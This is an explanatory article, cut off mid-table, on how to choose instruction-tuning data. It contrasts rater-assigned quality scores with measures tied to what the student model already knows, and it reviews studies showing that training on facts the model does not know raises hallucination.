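# Student-relative and absolute quality in selecting instruction-tuning data

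## How can the same answer be good training data for one model and bad for another?

Instruction tuning trains a language model to carry out requests rather than merely continue text. It starts from a base model, which developers have trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model has learned a good deal of grammar, fact and style but has had little training in answering requests. *RLSR* (2025), a paper on training methods, describes how a base model given a question will often repeat itself or go on writing the question. Developers therefore collect pairs of instructions and target answers, and train the model to reproduce the answers. This is usually called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.

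The choice of training pairs makes a large difference. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on Alpaca, a set of 52,002 pairs written by an OpenAI model. The model scored 51.9 on MT-Bench, a benchmark of instruction following, when trained on all the pairs and 60.5 when trained on a well-chosen 5%. Usually a human or machine rater chooses the pairs by scoring each answer for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, without regard to which model will train on them. That model is called the student, or in some papers the learner.

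### The training loss

Take an instruction x and a target answer y made of T tokens. SFT adjusts the student's parameters, θ, to make this sum small:

L(x, y; θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ), for t = 1 to T

Each term is the penalty for one token of the answer, given the instruction and the answer's earlier tokens. The penalty is zero if the student gives the correct token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gives 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives 0.01. Developers commonly leave the instruction's tokens out of the sum, as *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) notes, so the student learns to predict the answer from the instruction but not the instruction itself.

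*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient for each token in the vocabulary as the student's predicted probability minus the target probability, which is 1 for the token in the dataset and 0 for all others. The gradient for the dataset token is therefore −0.05 if the student already gave it a probability of 0.95, and close to −1 if the student thought it nearly impossible. The same pair produces different updates in two students because the gradient depends on each student's own predictions.

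### Absolute and student-relative quality

Absolute quality is a function Q(x, y) of the instruction x and the answer y, and its value is the same whichever model trains on the pair. This holds even when a language model does the rating, because the rater's parameters stay the same whichever student comes next. Student-relative quality is a function U(x, y; θ) that also depends on the student's parameters θ, so it can differ between two students, or for one student before and after a round of training. *MADS* (2026), a paper on choosing small training sets, makes the same distinction between "data-aware" and "model-aware" methods.

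*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) already treated a dataset's difficulty as relative to a family of models. Recent work narrows this to one model at one point in training. In *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) define a score S(q, a; θ) for each correct answer a to a question q. The score estimates how much the student's parameters θ would have to change to fit the answer, and they recompute it after every round because θ has changed.

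The clearest evidence that the quality of training data depends on the student model is a reversal, where two students learn best from different sets of answers. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) report several in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* They had 11 teachers (models that write the target answers) each solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five base models on each teacher's solutions. Qwen-3-14B averaged 77.1 on four mathematics tests when trained on solutions from the very large DeepSeek-R1, and 74.6 when trained on solutions from the small Qwen-3-8B. Qwen-2.5-7B did better with Qwen-3-8B's solutions (52.0) than with DeepSeek-R1's (47.3). No absolute score can account for this, because it would rank the two sets of solutions the same way for both students.

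Some of the solutions may have been wrong, which would make the teachers harder to compare but could not alone cause the reversal. Hu and colleagues kept only questions that all nine of their teachers had answered correctly, and the more accurate teacher still did not reliably produce the more accurate student. Both experiments are about mathematics, however, where a student mostly needs methods, and answers full of facts raise a different problem.

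### An invented biography

In a fictional example, an instruction asks who Ilona Tarsenyi was, and the target answer is "Ilona Tarsenyi was a botanist, born in Szeged, who catalogued the mosses of the Tatra mountains and died in 1962." The answer contains four atomic claims, which are single statements that can be checked separately: her profession, her birthplace, her work on mosses and the year of her death. Suppose a rater confirms that all four are true, finds the sentence clear and to the point, and gives it five out of five.

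Student A can recall all four claims without help. Student B can recall that Tarsenyi was a botanist and worked on mosses, but not where she was born or when she died. Q is five for both students.

Student A assigns the word "Szeged" (treated here as one token) a probability of, say, 0.6. The penalty is 0.51 and the push on that token is −0.4. Student B predicts only that some Hungarian town might follow, so it spreads its probability over many places and gives "Szeged" 0.002. The penalty is 6.2 and the push is −0.998. Much the same happens at "1962".

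Student A already knows the facts, so the pair mostly teaches it to present them in one sentence, with the profession first and the death last. Student B is trained to use the same format, but also to state two facts it doesn't know. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) describes these as two intertwined signals, one about how to answer and one about which claims to produce, and the loss does not separate them.

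Student B can lower the loss either by storing the new links between Tarsenyi, Szeged and 1962, or by becoming more likely to put a plausible town and year in those positions in any biography. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes the second route more precisely. Among the answer distributions that ignore the question, one minimises the total loss over all the training examples whose content the student lacks. The paper calls this an intelligent "blind guess". A student that drifts towards it fits the training data better but becomes less truthful about obscure botanists.

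Becker and colleagues call an example knowledge-aligned for a base model if the model knows every claim that the answer requires but the instruction does not provide. The Tarsenyi pair is knowledge-aligned for A but not for B. They strictly distinguish "known" from "supported", which means that outside evidence backs the claim. A rater who looks up a claim can establish that it is supported, but not whether B knows it.

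If the answer is shortened to "Ilona Tarsenyi was a botanist who catalogued the mosses of the Tatra mountains," a rater who values detail will probably score it lower. The longer version is likely better training data for student A, since it shows how much detail to give, but the shorter one may well be better for student B. In that case, Q and U rank the two answers in opposite orders.

### Fit, difficulty and knownness

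"Relative to the student" is still too loose, because at least three properties of an answer depend on the student.

- **Fit** is how probable the student already finds the target answer, word for word. Perplexity is the usual measure.
- **Difficulty** is how little the instruction helps the student to arrive at the answer. The instruction-following difficulty score (IFD) compares the student's loss on the answer with and without the instruction. Pointwise V-information, which *Data Checklist* (2024) uses, rests on a similar idea, with high values for easy examples.
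- **Knownness** is the degree to which the student can produce the facts in the answer from its own parameters.

A student model can know a fact and still give low probability to an answer that states it. Knowledge and probability often go together, as they do at "Szeged", so it is easy to mistake a measure of one for a measure of the other. In the mildest kind of mismatch, which *Express Your Doubts* (2025) discusses as surface-form competition, a model divides its probability between "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", so each wording looks less likely than the answer they share.

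Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) report a much starker case in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They trained a small model on the capitals of fictional countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." The model then completed that sentence correctly for 99.5% of the facts they tested, but its accuracy was zero when the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:". The model still had the facts, because accuracy on the list entry rose to 96.3% when the researchers replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state from the successful wording. Anyone who used the probability of the capital in a list to judge whether the model knew a fact would have marked all of these facts as new.

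The opposite also happens. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave models a Wikipedia passage up to the point where a fact appears, then either let them continue it or asked a direct question. With the passage, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply 95–98% of the facts. Without it, and without intermediate reasoning, they failed to recall 25–33%. The test of recall was strict, requiring a model to answer four questions correctly, two of which ran in reverse from the answer to the subject. Still, fitting a fact well inside a helpful passage is plainly weaker than knowing it. By the four-question test, Jang's model does not know its capitals at all, which is a reason to treat knowledge as a matter of degree.

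A model can even encode a correct answer that it almost never produces. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of three mid-sized models. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, although the model never generated that answer in 1,000 attempts.

An answer that depends on reasoning can be difficult for a student model even when no fact is missing. A student asked for 4,817 × 3,962 may have learned the multiplication table and the method, yet still predict the digits of 19,084,954 poorly, so the answer fits badly and its difficulty is high. Becker and colleagues count content that rests on general reasoning as known by default and never remove it. Difficulty can also differ from fit. If the instruction asks for the letters of the alphabet, the letters after "A, B, C" are nearly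 certain with or without the instruction, so the answer fits very well. But a difficulty score based on how much the instruction improves prediction will rate the example as difficult, because the instruction hardly helps.

How to handle a token that the model finds unlikely depends on why it is unlikely. Xie and colleagues point out that a low probability can mean a doubtful label, where the dataset happened to contain one of several equally good words, or a gap in knowledge that SFT is supposed to fill. They would keep training on the gap, with extra guidance from a teacher model. Becker and colleagues would remove the claim, because they think a model needs far more exposure to learn a fact reliably than SFT provides. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Xie and colleagues tested their method on reasoning data, where the gap is mostly in skill, while Becker and colleagues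 are concerned with names, dates and places.

### What counts as a good selection

All these scores are proxies for how well the student performs after training. If Train(θ, S) is the student that results from training on a subset S of the available pairs, the developer's aim is to choose S, within some budget, to maximize Perf(Train(θ, S)). Strictly, a pair's value depends on what else is in S, since the student learns less about manner from the tenth biography than from the first. U(x, y; θ) is a convenient simplification that scores each pair separately.

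Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, complain that "data quality" usually goes undefined, and they define it by this kind of outcome. They ranked training examples by each of four simple metrics, split each ranking into three bins of about equal token count, and trained a separate model on every bin, for 48 runs in all. The most dependable predictor of a good result was the length of the answer divided by the length of the prompt, which is an absolute measure. So the best available predictor can be absolute even though a good result is always relative to a student.

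They measured perplexity on held-out data and had a language model grade the trained students' answers, but they did not test factual accuracy separately. Perf is several quantities, and the two that matter most here are how well the student follows instructions and how often its statements are true. Si and colleagues show how far these two can diverge. They trained the same Llama 3 model on pairs chosen in different ways from a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4. "Familiarity" in their study is narrower than knownness. It combines two measures, the consistency among the student's own sampled answers and how many of those answers match the target in meaning.

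| Pairs used for training | Supported claims in biographies (FActScore) | Instruction following (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| 5%, by a quality rating alone | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| 5%, by familiarity alone | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| 5%, by both | 50.5 | 64.6 |

Selecting by familiarity gives the best result in the middle column but loses more than 15 points of instruction following. More than half of the claims in the biographies still lacked support when the data was selected by rating, which gives the best result in the right-hand column. Averaging the two rankings recovers most of both benefits, at least for this model and dataset.

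The loss was smaller when Becker and colleagues rewrote answers to remove claims that the student could not recall. Its score on IFEval, a test with mechanically checkable instructions, fell from 57.5 to 54.3. The whole drop came from 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly for creative writing, which the student now refused. Changing the training method can also limit the loss of factual accuracy. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, and its accuracy on held-out factual questions fell 7.4 points from its peak. When they used the same examples with a method that keeps the student's predictions closer to its earlier ones, accuracy fell 1.7 points, and the student did slightly better on AlpacaEval, their test of instruction following.

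## Why do quality raters leave the student out?

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early system for rating instruction data automatically, which later papers often use as a baseline. For each example in Alpaca, the system gave ChatGPT the instruction, any accompanying input (such as a sentence to complete) and the answer, and asked for an accuracy score from 0 to 5 with an explanation. The prompt did not mention the model to be trained and would have been the same for any other model.

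ChatGPT graded in half-point steps. After looking at the distribution of scores, Chen and colleagues kept every example that scored 4.5 or higher, which left 9,229 of 52,002. They trained LLaMA, an open model from Meta, on these examples, using the same script and settings that had produced the original Alpaca model from the full set.

### What the scores separated

Some low scores went to answers that no student could use. For an instruction to design a company logo, the dataset had only a placeholder for missing output, which ChatGPT scored 2.0. ChatGPT also made mistakes. It gave 2.0 to an answer that said a banana is a vegetable and not an animal, because it misread the answer as saying a banana is an animal.

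Most of the filtering happened higher up the scale, though. A cut-off of 4.0 would have kept about 39,000 examples, so roughly 30,000 must have scored exactly 4.0 and missed the cut by half a point. The published examples suggest that answers lost marks for lacking detail. ChatGPT described a comparison of commercial and investment banks as mostly accurate but gave it 4.0, citing a lack of specific examples and too little on regulation. Chen and colleagues also applied the method to Dolly, a set of 15,000 answers written by people. ChatGPT called one of these, a one-line definition of a bicameral legislature, accurate, concise and clear, but gave it 4.0 because it lacked additional information or examples.

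So a score labelled "accuracy" partly measured detail. That matters for a student like B in the Tarsenyi example, because each added detail is another claim the student may not know.

### Did the selected data work better?

The models trained on the filtered and full sets answered 730 instructions from four test collections. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, because language-model judges tend to favour one position. The filtered model did better on all four collections, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. Three people also compared the 13B models on 160 of the instructions, and by majority vote the filtered model won 63, lost 33 and tied 64. The filtered model also beat a model trained on 9,000 random examples, so the gain did not come simply from using less data.

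MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, was an exception. The 7B model scored 40.86 after training on the full set, 38.78 on the filtered set and 36.93 on the random one, and the 13B models ranked in the same order. Selecting data by rating therefore recovered a bit under half of the points lost by training on a smaller dataset. On three other benchmarks, the filtered set beat the full one by less than a point. These results don't show whether the student had begun to invent facts, because MMLU supplies the possible answers and the GPT-4 judge scored helpfulness, relevance and level of detail along with accuracy.

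Rating examples one at a time also changed the mix of tasks. The filter kept 12% of the examples that mentioned a common programming language (85 of 718), compared with 18% of the whole set. Chen and colleagues attribute the 7B model's failure to improve at coding after training on the filtered data to this change.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, got a worse result from the same kind of scoring. They used it to choose 6,000 examples for a 13B LLaMA model and tested the model on MT-Bench, here on its original scale of 1 to 10. With a pool of already good data, the model scored 5.61, compared with 5.84 for random selection. With a poorer pool, it scored 4.44, compared with 4.93. They found that ChatGPT gave many answers similar, very high scores when it rated them separately. With so many near-ties, the choice of a top 6,000 is close to arbitrary,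 which could explain why the scoring did no better than random selection, but not why it did worse.

Liu and colleagues' remedy was to have ChatGPT compare answers. For 2,000 Alpaca examples, ChatGPT rewrote each answer five times to make it more helpful, relevant, deep, creative or detailed, then ranked and scored all six versions together. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B LLaMA model to predict such scores for the rest of the data. Selecting data with this scorer gave 6.19 on the good pool and 5.67 on the poor one.

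A much simpler rule, choosing the longest answers, gave 5.94 and 5.65, which makes the improvement less impressive. On the poor pool, the trained scorer did hardly better than this rule. One published case shows how this can happen. An instruction asked for a book about a political movement, and ChatGPT scored four successively longer answers 2, 3, 4 and 5. Partway through the series, the book's title lost its opening words, "A Matter Of Resistance", so at least one version of the title was inexact, but the score kept rising.

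### What human raters look for

Human raters get fuller instructions, with more careful guidance on length. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The instructions for the final evaluations define a good answer as helpful, truthful and harmless, and warn against long or rambling ones. In borderline cases, the contractors had to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

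When they labelled training data, however, the contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness. Ouyang and colleagues reversed the order for the final evaluations because they cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness. They left making the same change in the training labels to later work, since it would have meant deciding when a model should refuse.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives even more detailed guidelines. Its ratings were meant for training reward models, which predict human judgements, and not for selecting SFT data, but the criteria are of the same kind. At least three people scored each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A 4 for correctness meant that the answer contained nothing false or misleading and included every necessary detail. Helpfulness scores correlated very closely with correctness (0.94) and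 hardly at all with verbosity (0.06). These raters rewarded complete answers, but not length for its own sake.

In two places, the guidelines come close to addressing the limits of a model's knowledge. One tells raters to score an answer that declines for lack of internet access above one that makes up facts. This accounts for the limits of the model that wrote the answer, which may differ from those of the model that will train on it. The other tells raters to skip questions about the assistant itself, such as "Hi ChatGPT, who created you?" The correct answer depends on which model is answering, so no rating could hold for every student. Raters could also tick a box to say they were unsure whether an answer was correct, but they had no box for whether it was within a student's knowledge.

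Developers still select data in this way. In *LegalOne* (2026), a report on a family of legal models, a general language model scores each prompt, chain of reasoning and answer from 1 to 10 on several qualities, and the developers discard any example with a score below 7. In *FineInstructions* (2026), a small judge model scores synthetic instruction-answer pairs from 1 to 5, and only those with 4 or more stay in the training data.

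### Why the student is missing

None of these sources directly explains why its raters leave the student out. Some give related reasons, and their procedures suggest others.

One stated reason is that raters stand in for users. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to infer what the user wanted. Chen and colleagues chose accuracy as their criterion because it matches what people expect from a model's answers, and Liu and colleagues appeal to people's preference for accurate, detailed and helpful answers. This may explain why raters leave the student out, though this is an inference, since a user who reads a good answer has no reason to care what the model knew before training. But the user never reads the training example, only what the student writes after training, often about something else, and the quality of that writing depends on what the student knew before training.

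A second reason is that researchers took the rating over from model evaluation. No source states this, but the wording of the prompts makes it very likely. Liu and colleagues list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria for ranking training answers. A standard prompt for judging finished models, which Chen and colleagues reproduce, lists the same six in the same order. Chen and colleagues' own prompt for rating data begins almost word for word like the one they used to evaluate models, and it treats the training answer as the performance of an "AI assistant". Prompts for the two tasks still overlap. Necula and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 judge their trained models for correctness, instruction following, relevance, completeness and clarity, criteria that would serve equally well for rating data.

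The borrowed question means something different in data selection, because the student didn't write the answers being rated. In an evaluation, the model under test wrote the answer, so a false claim is evidence about that model. A perfect score for one of Alpaca's answers is evidence about the OpenAI model that wrote it, not about LLaMA, the student. Borrowing the question also makes the filter look better than it is, because data chosen for its detail will tend to produce a student preferred by a judge that favors detail.

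Another reason is that many different students may be trained on the same dataset. This is also an inference, based on how people publish and reuse data. Wang and colleagues released their ratings for anyone to train on, under a licence that allows commercial use. Researchers have used Alpaca's instructions to train LLaMA, LLaMA-2, Llama 3 and Qwen models. Some of these did not exist when the dataset came out, so its creators could not have rated answers for them. A score published with a dataset has to make sense for every student trained on it, as a correctness score does.

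The most direct explanation is that a rater cannot see what a model knows. Goldberg (2023) makes this point in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, an essay that builds on a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. Goldberg writes that we want a model to answer from its internal knowledge, but we don't know what that knowledge contains. People who supply correct answers will therefore inevitably include some that the model doesn't know, and Goldberg argues that imitating these teaches it to make things up.

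Goldberg also applies the argument to open models trained on GPT outputs, such as Alpaca. The open model probably knows different facts from the GPT model, so it may learn to invent answers to questions that only the GPT model could answer, and to decline questions that it could have answered.

Ouyang and colleagues faced the same obstacle in evaluation, and they made a substitution similar to the one raters of training data make. Measuring honesty would have meant comparing a model's output with its beliefs, and they saw no way to infer beliefs from a "big black box". They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the model's statements about the world are true.

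The point holds for a rater who reads only an instruction and an answer, but a developer who has the student model can find out more by querying it, as Si and colleagues did.

The last reason is the computation needed to score the data again for every student. In *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that models differ in what they can do and that developers should choose data for a given model. To compute their score, a developer runs that model over each answer twice, once with a similar worked example in the prompt and once without. A developer who changes the student has to repeat both passes over the whole dataset. Jiang and colleagues present the dependence on the model as a strength, so it is an inference that others avoid such scores because of the repetition.

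Absolute ratings are not always cheaper, however. Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025) point out in *T-SHIRT* that human annotation and calls to commercial models are expensive. Liu and colleagues could afford to have ChatGPT score only 50,000 examples from each pool. Wang and colleagues needed an average of 3.4 people per answer and excluded about half of all annotations. By contrast, Fu and colleagues took about 40 minutes on one GPU to select from 52,000 examples with a variant of the instruction-following difficulty score. They kept computation low by using GPT-2, a small and old model, in place of the student, which makes their score absolute.

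An absolute rating can be reused for every student, while a student-specific score has to be recomputed for each one. If a rating costs r per example and a student-specific score costs s, the rating is cheaper over k students when r < k × s. Someone who publishes a dataset for hundreds of students will therefore usually be better off with ratings, but a company that trains one model may not be.

### What absolute ratings do well

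Absolute ratings remove a lot of bad data. In *DKL* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored question-answer pairs from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and the researchers dropped everything below 10. This caught about 71% of the pairs that people had marked as ill-formed, and cut one set from 2,269 pairs to 1,554. These were test questions, but the same faults occur in training data. The judge in *FineInstructions* also removed broken templates and answers that the source document did not support. A student's own predictions are a poor guide to such faults, because a student that has learned a common misconception will assign a high probability to an answer that repeats it.

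Recent evidence suggests that selecting data by quality ratings helps training. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared subsets of various sizes for training Llama-2-7B-Chat. Data that DeepSeek-V3 had rated highly generally gave better results than random data, although random data sometimes matched it at intermediate sizes.

The benefits also carry over from one student to another. Chen and colleagues found that their 9,229 examples beat the full set for LLaMA-2 as well as for LLaMA. When they used Claude 2 as the rater instead of ChatGPT, the selected data still beat the full set on three of the four test collections. Liu and colleagues trained three models on one selection of 10,000 examples, chosen for complexity and diversity as well as quality. Two columns of their results tell rather different stories:

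| Student | MT-Bench, random → selected | TruthfulQA, random → selected |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 13B | 6.03 → 6.60 | 57.4 → 55.0 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 5.78 → 6.79 | 44.8 → 54.6 |

Mistral 7B, the third student, gained most on MT-Bench, from 5.89 to 7.32. Instruction following improved for every student, as it should if the absolute score is good. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, the same data helped LLaMA-2 a great deal and slightly hurt LLaMA-1. Some of the difference may be due to chance in the random samples, and TruthfulQA doesn't test obscure facts. Still, the transfer of gains in instruction following isn't a good reason to assume that gains in truthfulness transfer too.

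Raters can also agree on the quality of texts without predicting how useful they will be. In *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026), four language-model judges and six human experts ranked four bodies of text in the same order of quality, but the higher-ranked texts did not improve the accuracy of a system that had to find answers in them. This was a test of retrieval rather than training.

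The best argument for absolute rating is that truth does not depend on the student. Tarsenyi's year of death is the same whatever a model has learned. A test of knownness cannot replace a check on truth if it only checks whether the student agrees with the target answer. If a student confidently dates her death to 1926, such a test would count a training answer with the same mistake as known, and it would take a rater who looked up the date to reject it.

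## Why can a correct answer harm a model that does not know it?

A rater who confirms that Tarsenyi died in 1962 keeps a false date out of the training data, but training on the true date can still make student B less truthful. SFT is a form of imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's behavior. Imitation works badly when the expert has information that the learner lacks.

### From imitation to invention

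Let h stand for what the expert knows and the student doesn't, such as Tarsenyi's birthplace. The expert writes the answer y with h in view. The student sees only the instruction x, so the best it can do is match the average over every value that h might have:

p(y | x) = Σₕ p(h | x) · p(y | x, h)

Sampling an answer from this average is the same as drawing a value of h at random, in proportion to its plausibility, and then writing as the expert would after looking it up. A student that imitates perfectly will therefore write a biography that names a plausible town without a "probably", because the expert knew the town and had no reason to hedge. If 50 towns seem equally likely, about 49 in 50 such biographies will name the wrong one.

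Student B's probabilities can still be perfectly calibrated, with 2% on each town, but the reader sees only a confident sentence and can't tell that the student didn't know the answer. The same problem arises when the student lacks a skill. An expert who is good at mental arithmetic will write down a product without using a calculator, and a student that is worse at arithmetic will learn to do the same. Where the expert knows less than the student, imitation teaches the student to hold back what it knows.

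John Schulman applied this reasoning to chatbots in the 2023 talk that Goldberg's essay builds on. According to The Decoder, Schulman described the base model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from the graph and outputs tokens. Training on "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to output a fact already in the graph. But if *Solo* is not in the graph, training the model to name the spin-off film about Han Solo teaches it to answer without having the relevant fact.

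Goldberg's argument applies only to questions that call for the model's own knowledge, not to summaries of a supplied text or creative writing. If the model knows the answer, training strengthens the link between the question and the knowledge it has stored. If it doesn't, it may memorize the pair, which does no harm but doesn't help with any other question. Or it may generalize from the pair and learn to make up answers.

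Goldberg writes that the argument "provably holds", but this is true of only part of it. The SFT loss has no term for what the student knows, so training pushes it towards the target answer whether or not it knew the fact. How the student responds is an empirical matter. No proof shows that it will generalize instead of memorizing, or that a habit picked up from obscure questions will spoil its answers to easy ones.

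One commenter on the essay challenged this, arguing that training all of a model's weights stores new facts much as pre-training does, so there is no reason to expect lying. Another pointed out that InstructGPT's supervised models hallucinated less than its base models. That comparison is weak evidence, because supervised and base models differ in many ways besides their exposure to unknown facts. A fair test would train students on the same number of examples in the same format and vary only how many of the answers they already knew.

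### The effect of unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, on short questions such as "Where is Paris located?", built from the public database Wikidata. The model had to answer these closed-book questions from memory. They counted a fact as unknown if the base model never produced it in 170 attempts. Every training set had 6,142 questions covering the same 12 relations (birthplace, record label and so on), and the sets differed only in their share of unknown facts.

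The training and test sets had no subjects or answers in common, so a student will almost always fail on test facts that the base model didn't know, however it was trained. A difference in test accuracy between two students therefore comes mostly from questions that the base model could answer. Gekhman and colleagues call a wrong answer to one of these questions a hallucination with respect to pre-existing knowledge. Schulman and Goldberg predicted a slightly different error, in which the model invents a birthplace it never knew rather than getting a familiar one wrong.

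The student learned unknown facts slowly. Its accuracy on a separate development set peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the data), when it had fitted most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues continued training to 50 epochs. Development accuracy fell as the student learned the unknown facts, and by the end it reproduced every training answer.

To find out whether the unknown examples did harm or had no effect, the researchers removed them and trained on the rest. At the best stopping point, removing them made almost no difference, so the unknown examples had been neutral. After 50 epochs, models trained on the full set did clearly worse than those trained on the reduced set, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts. Long training on the reduced set did little damage, so repetition alone can't be the cause.

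The most extreme training set contained only unknown facts. Test accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 epochs. On the facts the base model had known best, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. With the natural mixture, in which about a third of the facts were unknown, overtraining lowered overall accuracy only slightly, from 43.5% to 41.8%.

Gekhman and colleagues summarized the pattern with a linear regression over all their training sets and epochs:

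Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (N_known / |D|) − 8.3 · (N_unknown / |D|)

Here |D| is the size of the training set, and the two N's count the known and unknown examples that the student has fitted so far. Fitting another tenth of the dataset raises accuracy by 0.73 points if the facts are known and lowers it by 0.83 points if they are unknown. The two shares account for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86), but the formula is only a rough guide. For a set that is half unknown and completely fitted, it predicts 36.4% accuracy, but the measured accuracy was 38.8%. The student fits unknown facts late, so the number fitted also rises with training time. The regression can't fully separate these two effects, so the deletion experiment is better evidence of cause.

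Accuracy also fell on other kinds of question. On seven relations absent from the training data, the same regression gave 36.2, +3.2 and −3.0, with an R² of 0.95. The student lost at most about 6 points on these relations, compared with 14 on the trained ones. For example, learning where an obscure place is located made it worse at naming who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the student had learned to answer without support from what it knows.

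They also replaced each unknown answer with "I don't know" in a set where half the facts were unknown. The student then attempted 58.7% of the test questions at the best stopping point and 55.6% after 50 epochs, and was right on 61.8% of its attempts both times. With the original answers, it attempted every question, and its accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% between the same two points. Relabelling prevented this drop, but the student also declined some questions it would have got right, since it correctly answered only 36.3% of all questions at the best stopping point (58.7% × 61.8%), compared with 43.0% before relabelling.

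These results come from one model trained on a single task, with answers of a few words. Becker and colleagues cite other studies that found the same effect in long answers and in individual claims within them.

Even a few epochs are not always safe. In Gekhman and colleagues' setup, an epoch was only about 48 updates to the model, because each update used 128 examples. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, by Kaplan and colleagues, used 16,000 examples in batches of 16, or 1,000 updates per epoch. In that setup, accuracy on known facts began to fall after one or two epochs.

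### Answers to unfamiliar questions

A count of correct answers can't measure how training changes a student's responses to questions it had no chance of getting right. Kang and colleagues studied these questions and hypothesized that, on any unfamiliar question, a student falls back on the "blind guess" it learned from its unfamiliar training examples.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, this was true only of the familiar questions, while half the unfamiliar questions had B as the answer and the other half had C. Both models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set moved towards giving all four letters equal probability, while the other moved towards B and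 C because it had learned to choose those letters when it didn't know the answer.

An experiment with TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, more closely resembles the choice involved in selecting data. Kang and colleagues trained one model on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. They trained a second model with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, and it declined more often as familiarity fell. A third model had the same number of "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions, and it declined at about the same rate whether or not a question was familiar. The labels therefore taught the model when to decline only if they were on questions it didn't know, and finding those questions required testing the student.

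This is good evidence for the step in Goldberg's argument that needed it. It also weakens Goldberg's conclusion that developers must use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model learned to guess at unfamiliar questions when declining also scored −3, and to decline them when declining scored 0. A guess with probability p of being right scores 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 on average, which is better than 0 only when p is above 0.6. Reinforcement learning therefore discourages made-up answers only if declining scores higher than guessing does on average. Goldberg anticipated this and suggested a medium-low score for declining and a strongly negative one for errors.

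### Forgetting as a rival explanation

A habit of guessing explains why a student invents a birthplace for a botanist it doesn't know, but it less obviously explains errors about places the student already knew. Kaplan and colleagues argue that those errors are mostly a kind of forgetting, in which new facts interfere with similar facts the model has already stored.

They first reproduced the decline in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, by training it on 8,000 well-known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. Its accuracy on held-out well-known facts peaked at 93% and ended at 78%. When they trained it on known facts alone, accuracy stayed near 96%. In two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy fell to about 85%.

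They then set out three explanations that make different predictions. If the student is learning to answer even when it doesn't know the answer, unknown facts should do similar damage whatever their subjects are called. If the student is running out of capacity to store facts, the damage should grow with the number of unknown facts, also regardless of the names. If unknown facts disturb the stored facts that most resemble them, the damage should depend heavily on the names.

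To separate these, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names blended from real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question was always which country the place is in, and the student learned every new fact in all conditions. With a million blended names, accuracy on held-out real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. Replacing the countries with invented ones or random labels hardly changed either result.

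They also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like place name with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of each type of name and those of real cities, where 1 means identical in direction. Then they trained the model on 10,000 facts of each type.

| Type of invented name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts (points) |
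|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
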